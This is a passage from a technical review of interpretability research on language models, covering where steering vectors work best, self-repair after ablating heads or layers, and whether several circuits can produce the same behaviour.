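Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart as evidence of a mismatch. All three models met only the second criterion, so layers where the probe did well tended to be somewhat better for steering, even though the peaks were far apart. For the Qwen model, the researchers trained the probes on audio or images and tested them on text, so the peak marks the layer where emotion looks most alike across these kinds of input. A probe trained and tested on text alone might peak elsewhere.

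In the Qwen model, adding the joy vector at layer 27 raised the judged probability of joy by 0.02, and a random vector of the same size raised it about as much. Adding joy vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Wang, Dang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one intervention with four, each as large relative to the stream as the one at layer 27. In a fairer comparison of single layers, steering at layer 18 alone gave an increase of 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, though its confidence interval just included zero. A larger scan of single layers found an effect of 0.19 at layer 18 and almost none in the first and last few layers. Layer 27 still looks like a poor place to steer emotion, but by a smaller margin than the 26-fold figure suggests.

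The evidence from MiniCPM is less convincing. Adding joy vectors at four of its layers together had no clear effect (an increase of 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero). Its best steering layer may be barely better than the others.

The researchers explain the mismatch by when the Qwen model selects its words. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens would rank highest if the model stopped there. A word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, a few layers after the steering peak. They suggest that steering works best after the model represents the emotion but before it selects a word.

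They turned this idea into a formula that multiplies probe accuracy by the number of remaining layers, each above some threshold. It predicts the best steering layer exactly for Qwen, but misses by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Since they fitted both thresholds separately for each model, the close predictions for Qwen and Phi-4 only weakly support the explanation.

### A score that does predict the best layer

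Other measurements predict the best steering layer much better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) scored each layer by the share of prompts for which the logit lens already ranks the correct next token first. The experiment covered five families of questions in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. One family asks the model to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For each family, Billa chose one target answer and built a difference-of-means vector from the prompts with that answer and the prompts with other answers. Billa then added the vector to the model's activations on the prompts with other answers and measured how much the target's probability rose.

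The table shows the increase in that probability at layers chosen in different ways:

| Question family | Best layer, found by trying all | Highest logit-lens score | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformations | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
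| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The score excludes the final layer, where the logit lens behaves oddly in this model. With the final layer included, the score still selects the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of the five families. For geography, however, it selects the final layer, where steering has almost no effect.

This is strong performance, but always choosing layer 24 does nearly as well, so steering at a late layer explains much of the result for these questions. The score does carry some information beyond depth, since across all five families and 26 layers it still correlated with the steering effect at 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number. Some of the vectors also rest on very little data. The target answer for analogies appeared in only three prompts, and the one for word transformations in four.

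The trained probes distinguished the target prompts from the others with more than 93% accuracy at *every* layer. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a classifier can nearly always separate two groups, so accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. For refusal in a small Llama model, however, the layers where harmful and harmless requests were easier to separate were also better for steering (a correlation of 0.945 over eight layers). But the first three layers already separated between 65% and 88% of the requests, while steering there had no useful effect.

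Billa's score works because it measures almost the same thing that the intervention changes. Apart from the normalisation step, adding a vector to the residual stream adds the logits that the final matrix would compute from that vector alone. If a late layer represents "November" in the form that the final matrix uses, a vector built from "November" prompts will raise the logit of "November" directly. This resembles the change from "Mary" to "John" after all of GPT-2's heads have run.

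The logit-lens score is therefore a poor guide to where the model computes the answer. In the sequence family, a small neural network could recover the correct token from layer 1 for more than half of the prompts, whereas the score didn't pass 10% until layer 19. In the middle layers, where the network could recover most answers but the score was zero, steering had almost no effect.

This may also explain why late layers worked well for Billa and the last layer failed for Wang, Dang and colleagues. Billa wanted the model to produce one particular token and built each vector from prompts that call for that token. Wang, Dang and colleagues built their emotion vectors from activations averaged over whole inputs, and wanted a joyful passage of up to 80 tokens. A vector that distinguishes joyful inputs from neutral ones needn't point towards the words of a joyful reply.

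### Located heads against random heads

Comparing layers can't show whether the right components within them matter. An experimenter can test this by steering the located heads and comparing the result with steering the same number of random heads. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) did this for refusing requests, giving less flattering feedback and writing in verse. To rank the heads for verse, they ran the model on a request for prose, replaced one head's output with its value on a request for verse, and measured how much this raised the likelihood of a verse answer relative to a prose one. They then steered the highest-ranked heads in three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters.

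An answer counted as a success only if another language model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all three models, the three behaviours, three steering methods and many steering strengths, the success rates were:

| How the researchers chose the heads | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
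| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

These averages probably understate the benefit of a good ranking because they include runs that steered every head, where the ranking makes no difference, and runs that steered half of them, where the selections overlap heavily. For verse in the SOLAR model, with difference-of-means vectors, heads chosen by patching averaged 0.46, compared with 0.13 for random heads. This is good evidence that causal localisation can help with steering.

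But the method of localisation matters a lot, since heads chosen by zeroing did no better than random ones. Zeroing finds heads the model needs on the original prompt, and it can miss important heads because later components may compensate for their absence. Patching measures what happens when a head receives the signal from a contrasting prompt, which is close to what steering does. One of the three steering methods replaces each head's output with a scaled version of its average over the contrasting prompts. Hase and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in which tracing predicted editing success best when the editing task most resembled tracing.

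Steering a random 3% of the heads was sometimes enough to make feedback less flattering on every prompt in the set used to build the vectors. On some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a selected few. Patching also had less of an advantage when the researchers trained the steering intervention instead of averaging activations. At least one of their causal rankings beat a baseline (either probes or random heads) in 94% of comparisons with difference-of-means vectors, but in only 44% with trained ones. Training can apparently produce the behaviour from many different sets of heads.

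When steering random heads works just as well, success at the located heads is not evidence that the localisation was right. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suspect that choosing the right heads would matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once.

### What a mismatch says about a circuit

A circuit usually spans many layers, so a single best layer for steering can't confirm or contradict the whole circuit. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, a vector that imitates the repeated-name signal should work best before the name movers run, while one that directly raises the logit of "John" should still work after them. The two vectors would have different best layers, and both results would be compatible with the circuit.

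The best layer for steering also can't show whether a vector added before the circuit acts through it or goes around it. Testing that requires freezing the circuit's components. If the best layer differs from the located layer, this counts against the claim that interventions can change the behaviour *only* at the located layer, but not against the usual claim of a circuit analysis, which is about ordinary inputs.

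Failure to steer at the located layer is harder to interpret. The circuit may be wrong, or the vector may lack the signal that the circuit uses. Whole-state patching, which copies in the real state from another prompt at the same token positions, can help tell which. If patching changes the answer and adding the vector doesn't, the site carries the relevant information and the problem is with the vector. If neither changes the answer, even though the circuit is supposed to pass the difference between those prompts through those positions, that is stronger evidence against the circuit analysis.

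## Why can a behaviour survive when its circuit is removed?

Ablating a circuit may barely change a behaviour even if the circuit normally produces it. Later components can compensate by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair. The effect of a steering vector may also fade before it reaches the output, or a steered model may drift off topic and then return to the question a few sentences later. A weak result from ablation or steering is therefore poor evidence that a component or direction doesn't matter.

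### Direct and total effects

A component affects the next token in two ways: the final matrix converts its output into logits, and later components use its output as input. The direct effect includes only the first, and a researcher can calculate it without ablating anything by multiplying the component's output by the final matrix's row for the correct token, with the normalisation scale fixed at its value in the intact run. To measure the total effect, which includes both, the researcher ablates the component, lets the rest of the model recompute, and records how much the token's logit changes.

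If nothing later in the model responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly the direct effect that the component lost. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap between the two as their measure of compensation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and the ablation removes all of it. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5.

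This is a net figure, because ablating a head can also remove input that later components need, which lowers the logit further and hides any compensation. The measure is also of little use for components that have no direct effect. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name act at the second "John", so they can influence the answer only through other heads.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

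Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any ordinary ones. They ablated all three name mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model then revealed other heads now writing the name, and they selected the eight with the most direct influence. Before the ablation, four of these heads had closely resembled name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two had favoured the subject.

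Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a similar result for the same circuit. Ablating the three name movers changed the original logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. Their model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and they tested it on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention layer or one MLP block at a time, replacing its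 output with the output it gave on other prompts.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer, the logit of the model's top answer fell by less than the layer's direct effect for most prompts and layers, even though ablation can also disrupt later components. After they ablated attention in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, and they called this the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer but lowered it less once the ablated attention layer had stopped promoting that answer.

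Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on selected prompts. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time across a million tokens of the model's training data, replacing the head's normal output with its output on unrelated text, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was only partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. The model might barely compensate for a head's removal on one token, yet compensate so much on another that it predicted the right token better than before.

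Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is fairly good news for circuit analysis. An analyst only needs to know which components are important, and a few usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their effects are substantially underestimated. This is less reassuring for the narrow sets of prompts that circuit analyses tend to use, such as Wang and colleagues' sentences, where repair was nearly complete.

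### Compensation without a backup

Some self-repair needs no spare component at all. Just before the final matrix, a normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to the stream's length. If a head was writing in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it makes the stream shorter. The scale falls to $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

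$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it directly, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$. The 2% change in scale makes up 0.19 of the missing 0.5, even though no later component's output has changed. The change in scale also multiplies the logit difference, so measuring that instead doesn't avoid the problem.

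Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in the Pythia models because the attention and MLP blocks of each layer run in parallel, so only normalisation follows a head in the last layer. They tested one such head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in every case when they set the output to zero. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

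Their second mechanism involves neurons that stop erasing a signal. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the formula gives $0.7x$ of self-repair. But no other component has taken over the head's role, since the head and the neuron together contributed only $0.3x$ before the ablation.

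A small number of neurons often did much of this erasing. In Llama-7B, the most important of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons weren't always the same. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An analyst could therefore find the erasing neurons for one set of prompts and miss those that matter for another.

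### Do the compensating components switch on?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their view, the compensating components were already responding to the ablated signal in the intact model, and ablation only changes that signal.

They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the core, that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The researchers moved the core gradually from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through the midpoint between the two statements ($\lambda = 0$), to its value on the partner ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured how much a later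 neuron or other direction $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. A straight line fitted well:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ opposes the core, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two values in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

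This is good evidence against components that stay inactive until the loss passes some threshold. It doesn't rule out backups that are inactive on ordinary inputs, because a component's contribution can be linear in $\lambda$ and still be zero at $\lambda = 1$, in the intact model. The toy backup route described earlier, for example, contributes $1 - \lambda$ on this scale, which fits the law exactly. To tell whether a component was already working against the core, a researcher has to check its contribution in the intact run as well as the slope.

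Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is much lower than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but both figures could be right because they are shares of different quantities. The 30% is a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text, while the 4.5% is a share of the changes in selected later components during a true-or-false task.

### Steering that fades between layers

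If later layers can offset a missing signal, they may also offset an added one. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) report what looks like an example in *Stories in Space*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy or sad the story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

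Adding the happiness vector at a single layer didn't change the ratings. Probes showed that the story registered as happier at the steered layer, but the difference disappeared a few layers later. Steering all the layers from 7 to 14 made the effect last until the output. The researchers attribute the fading after single-layer steering to self-repair.

Later probe readings could return to normal because later blocks wrote an opposing signal. But each layer's probe reads its own direction in the residual stream, so the readings could also return to normal if the vector stayed in the stream and no block converted it into the form that later probes detect. Measuring how far the stream remains displaced along the original vector would help distinguish these explanations. Steering eight layers also applies the push eight times, so the total amount of steering may matter as well as the number of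 layers.

In the same study, difference-of-means vectors did work at a single layer, so later layers in this model clearly don't undo every intervention. The failure may be partly due to the choice of vector, since the model may not use the direction that a probe reads.

### Recovery while the model is writing

Bigelow and colleagues observed fading within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token. A model can also recover over many tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. As each model answered, they used vectors from sparse autoencoder features to steer it towards an unrelated subject at every token it generated. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

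In one answer, a steering vector representing body positions led Llama-3.3-70B to begin its explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to optics. The vector was active throughout. The model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

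Off-topic text in the answer is evidently enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect that someone has altered its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic text from steered answers and gave it to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering, so continued steering makes a restart less likely to improve the answer.

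Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers scored how relevant the model's steered continuations were after three different beginnings:

| Text before the scored continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that helps counteract the vector.

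McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the restarts. They picked 26 features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question or belonged to another one. Ablating all 26 cut the share of answers with a restart by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts. The 26 features contribute to the behaviour, but most restarts still happened without them. About half of the features were more active on matching answers, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text.

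McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this kind of recovery from the Hydra effect. The Hydra effect can change the very next token, and it shows in the text only through the prediction it preserves, whereas a restart depends on the model reading words it has already written. Experimenters will therefore never see a restart if they score only the next token after a fixed text. If they score a whole answer, they may mistake a restart for weak steering. At 3.8%, successful restarts are too rare to explain most failures to steer, although the researchers counted only explicit ones and may have missed less obvious recoveries.

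### Reading a null result

When ablating a component has no effect on a behaviour, the component may play no part in it, or the rest of the model may compensate for the loss. For components near the output, the direct effect can often distinguish these cases. A name mover head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, while both effects are small for an irrelevant head. For earlier components, a small direct effect doesn't show which case applies.

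Testing heads one at a time can also miss the backups themselves. Gong and colleagues prove that, while the rest of the model is intact, a completely silent backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they ablated three other heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, their method's score fell to about 40%, so it was responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

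Single-layer steering may have no effect because the vector contains nothing that later components use, or because later components cancel it. In longer answers, the model may also return to the topic by itself. A failed attempt therefore does not show that the steered layer is irrelevant to the behaviour. If steering across several layers succeeds, that does not prove that later layers cancelled the single-layer steering, because the vector may have been too weak when applied at only one layer.

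### Does a silent backup belong in the circuit?

Wang and colleagues included the backup name movers in their circuit, as their completeness criterion requires. Gong and colleagues started with a circuit that lacked the backups and added the heads that their method ranked highest, which reduced the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. To check that the added heads were responsible for the repair, they froze those heads at their original values while ablating the name movers, and performance dropped sharply.

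If a circuit is supposed to describe how the model handles ordinary inputs, there is no obvious reason to include a backup head that contributes nothing on those inputs. Including backups also leaves no natural stopping point, because ablating them might reveal further backups, and repeating this enough times could add much of the model to the circuit. McGrath and colleagues leave open the related question of whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the components that would compensate for that layer's loss.

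Whether a head is silent also depends on the prompts. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers moving names in more general text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read, the backups moved names on the indirect-object task too. They suggest that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the earlier heads usually act first and remove the need for the later ones. If so, the label "backup" applies only to one family of sentences.

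The most useful circuit diagram would probably show the ordinary route and list the backups separately, with the damage that activates each one. Readers could then use it to predict the result of an ablation without concluding that the backups help produce "Mary" in an undamaged run.

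## Can several different circuits produce the same behaviour?

Researchers who find a faithful circuit often call it *the* circuit for a behaviour, even though others might pass the same test. These other circuits need not be backups that take over only when another part of the network fails. A network small enough to search completely can contain a great many circuits that pass.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

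In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

Next, they looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They accepted an interpretation if every neuron's activations were consistent with the gate they had assigned to it. The average circuit had 536 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

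Two subnetworks count as different circuits even if they differ by a single connection, so many of the 85 circuits probably overlap heavily, and the 45,000 mechanisms are not all unrelated. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler or sparser explanations didn't narrow them to one.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these toy networks but also performs far more tasks, so the results don't predict how many circuits it has for any one task. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

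### Two circuits for the indirect object

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Their search learns a score for every edge in the model's graph and keeps the edges with high scores. It favours circuits that do the task alone, contain few edges, and leave behind a model that can't do the task. After finding one circuit $R$, they repeat the search with a penalty for reusing its edges:

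$$\text{overlap penalty} \propto \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges and $p_e$ is roughly the probability that the new search keeps edge $e$.

Chen and colleagues found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, in a graph of about 32,500. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name higher on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, so most of the edges they found still differed. Results on eight other benchmarks were similar, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

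The two circuits look much more alike when compared by components. Each includes about 70% of the model's components, and their overlap is 64%, so they differ mostly in how they connect the same parts. Freezing every component in A would therefore freeze most of B too, so this experiment couldn't show which circuit a steering vector acts through.

Chen and colleagues say that both circuits are active when the model runs normally. Their removal test casts doubt on whether the two work independently, because removing A's edges reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though more than 90% of B's edges remained. Either B depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or connections outside both circuits interfere once A is gone.

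Further searches suggest that the shared edges matter. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits for this task, but three of those 11 achieved 86.7% accuracy on their own. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in the second-to-last layer, then to the output. Removing all three from the circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52%. In the full model, removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. Since removing one edge already breaks the chain, the extra loss from removing a second must involve other paths that use the same edges.

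Chen and colleagues conclude that even these edges aren't essential, because they found good circuits without them after splitting the task by the order of the names. But if the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by picking the first name, without detecting which name the sentence repeats. The circuits for each half may therefore be solving an easier problem than the full task.

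The three-edge circuit also shows how a test that sets everything else to zero can favour an unusual solution. Wang and colleagues had classed the circuit's attention head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. Here the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token. That would lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. The model would then reach the right answer by something like counting names, rather than by the steps in the original circuit analysis.

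Zero-ablation doesn't explain all the variety, however. Chen and colleagues also ran a different search method that replaces missing signals with values from other inputs. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when this search had to preserve only the answer to the task, but 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so stricter tests apparently leave fewer alternatives.

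### Why many subsets can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting several circuits. Suppose four components add 3.0, 1.0, 2.1 and 1.8 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The first two together add 4.0, and the last two add 3.9. Either pair alone makes the model choose "Mary", so a test that records only the chosen name gives the same result for both.

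With more components, such near-matches become unavoidable. Let a circuit contain $s$ of the $E$ available edges, let $B$ be the most that any edge can change a score, and let $D$ be the number of scores to match, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits tracked for each. The researchers divide the space of possible totals into boxes of width $\delta$. If

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

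then there are more circuits than boxes, so at least two circuits must fall into the same box. Their totals then differ by at most $\delta$ on every score. A stronger version of the condition guarantees a pair with few edges in common. If the model's preferred answer leads by a large enough margin, the small remaining difference doesn't change it.

The argument relies on three assumptions:

1. Removing an edge removes one term from a sum, and the model has no normalisation steps.
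2. On the prompts in question, the effects of edges on the logits add up almost linearly around the full model.
3. The preferred answer leads by at least some margin on every prompt, and removing edges changes each logit by less than half that margin.

Chen and colleagues call the assumptions mild, but the third assumes much of the conclusion. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other but could both be far from the full model, and the researchers assume that they aren't. The second assumption is also hard to accept for circuits that discard more than 96% of the edges, because a linear approximation is most reliable for small changes.

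The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one edge for each head or MLP, so GPT-2 small has only 156. Every additional score at least doubles the number of boxes, so the condition fails once a test covers more than about 150 prompts, even with only one score per prompt. The graph in the experiments has many more edges, so it would allow more prompts. The proof explains how several circuits could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

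### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

A smaller search can be exhaustive even in a pretrained language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. A demonstration by the company Goodfire inspired the study. In it, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz studied different neurons in much smaller models.

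Each question required two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons by their estimated and measured effects, then replaced their activations at the last token with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba". Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer.

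| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Among the 28 flipped questions, they existed for 13 of the 15 where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split doesn't mean much. The same pattern would arise if the neurons' effects simply added together. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes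 nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. In the experiments, a scaled sum of the individual effects fit the results for larger subsets fairly well.

Changing the answer through different subsets doesn't show that the model has several circuits that each produce "Scar". Some of the effect comes from disrupting the original answer without promoting the new one. Copying the same neurons' values from an unrelated two-step question still removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead in the median case.

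The samples are small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group for comparison with each. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from two logits and didn't check them by generating text. Where the 12 selected neurons contained no disjoint subsets, neurons elsewhere in the model might still have flipped the answer.

### Checking zero-ablation with other values

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed most of the usual checks for the wrong reason. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in each of ten questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing all 12 together. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

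But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values on *other* capital questions, the lead changed by 1% or less. The values were nearly the same on every question. A neuron's value typically differed by 0.12 from its average on the other questions, compared with a typical magnitude of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons removed a constant signal that the model relies on for these questions, and there was no sign that it removed information about which city was right.

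Resampling replaces an activation with its value on a comparable prompt. If zeroing a component damages the behaviour and resampling it doesn't, the component probably supplies something required on all the prompts, like the edge that carried position information in Miller and colleagues' toy transformer. Such a component may still be necessary for the task, so resampling can't show that it is irrelevant. On the two-step questions, resampling the neurons that Yavuz had selected by zeroing did about as much damage as zeroing them. Resampling can therefore give either result, unlike a comparison with random neurons, which both groups passed.

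### Different edges, one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. They studied a copying task in which a sequence of unrelated words starts to repeat, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, or 75 in total.

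Word frequency explained very little of the variation between circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. Across the five models, this gap ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Most of the disagreement appeared even when the researchers repeated the search with a new sample of words from the same band. The circuits from these repeated searches still worked almost equally well on each other's samples.

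The edges that appeared in only one band weren't specialised for it either. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all bands, performance on other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. The same method did detect specialisation in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

The level of detail at which circuits were compared mattered much more than word frequency. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but keeping every outgoing connection of the same components made them look almost sufficient. Adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap in the four larger models. A list of shared components would therefore suggest one nearly complete mechanism, while counting only the edges shared by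 all conditions would suggest a small core that can't do the task. Chen and colleagues' results also depend on the level of detail, with overlaps of 64% for components and 4% for edges.

Makou and colleagues agree that a search doesn't recover a unique set of edges, but they object to treating each set as a separate mechanism. Their search didn't penalise overlap between sets, so nothing pushed it away from a common core. Chen and colleagues' search did penalise overlap and still kept finding the same three edges. Both results are compatible with a small shared core and many interchangeable ways to connect the rest.

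Inputs can also differ in sentence template, not just word frequency. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found systematically different circuits for different templates of the indirect-object task. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether those circuits also worked on each other's templates.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

When researchers call a behaviour "distributed", they may mean that it needs many components at once, that any of several sets of components is enough, or that different inputs use different sets. These claims predict different results when an experimenter removes the sets separately and together. Suppose that A and B are two sets of components, and that the prompts come in two types:

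| Intervention | The behaviour needs both sets | Either set is enough | A handles type 1, B handles type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Fails | Works | Fails on type 1 |
| Remove B | Fails | Works | Fails on type 2 |
| Remove both | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keep only A and the parts that both sets rely on | Fails | Works | Works on type 1 |

Removing sets A and B one at a time shows whether the behaviour requires both sets or whether either is enough, and removing both together confirms that they matter at all. The experimenter has to score each type of prompt separately to detect whether different inputs use different sets. If A handles half of the prompts, removing it halves the average success rate, which could look as though A contributed a little on every prompt.

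If the model keeps working without the components in set A, set B may be a parallel route or only a backup. Measuring B's contribution in the intact run shows which. If the claim is about how the model chooses between answers, resampling is a better way to remove either set than zeroing, because zeroing can also remove signals that every answer needs.

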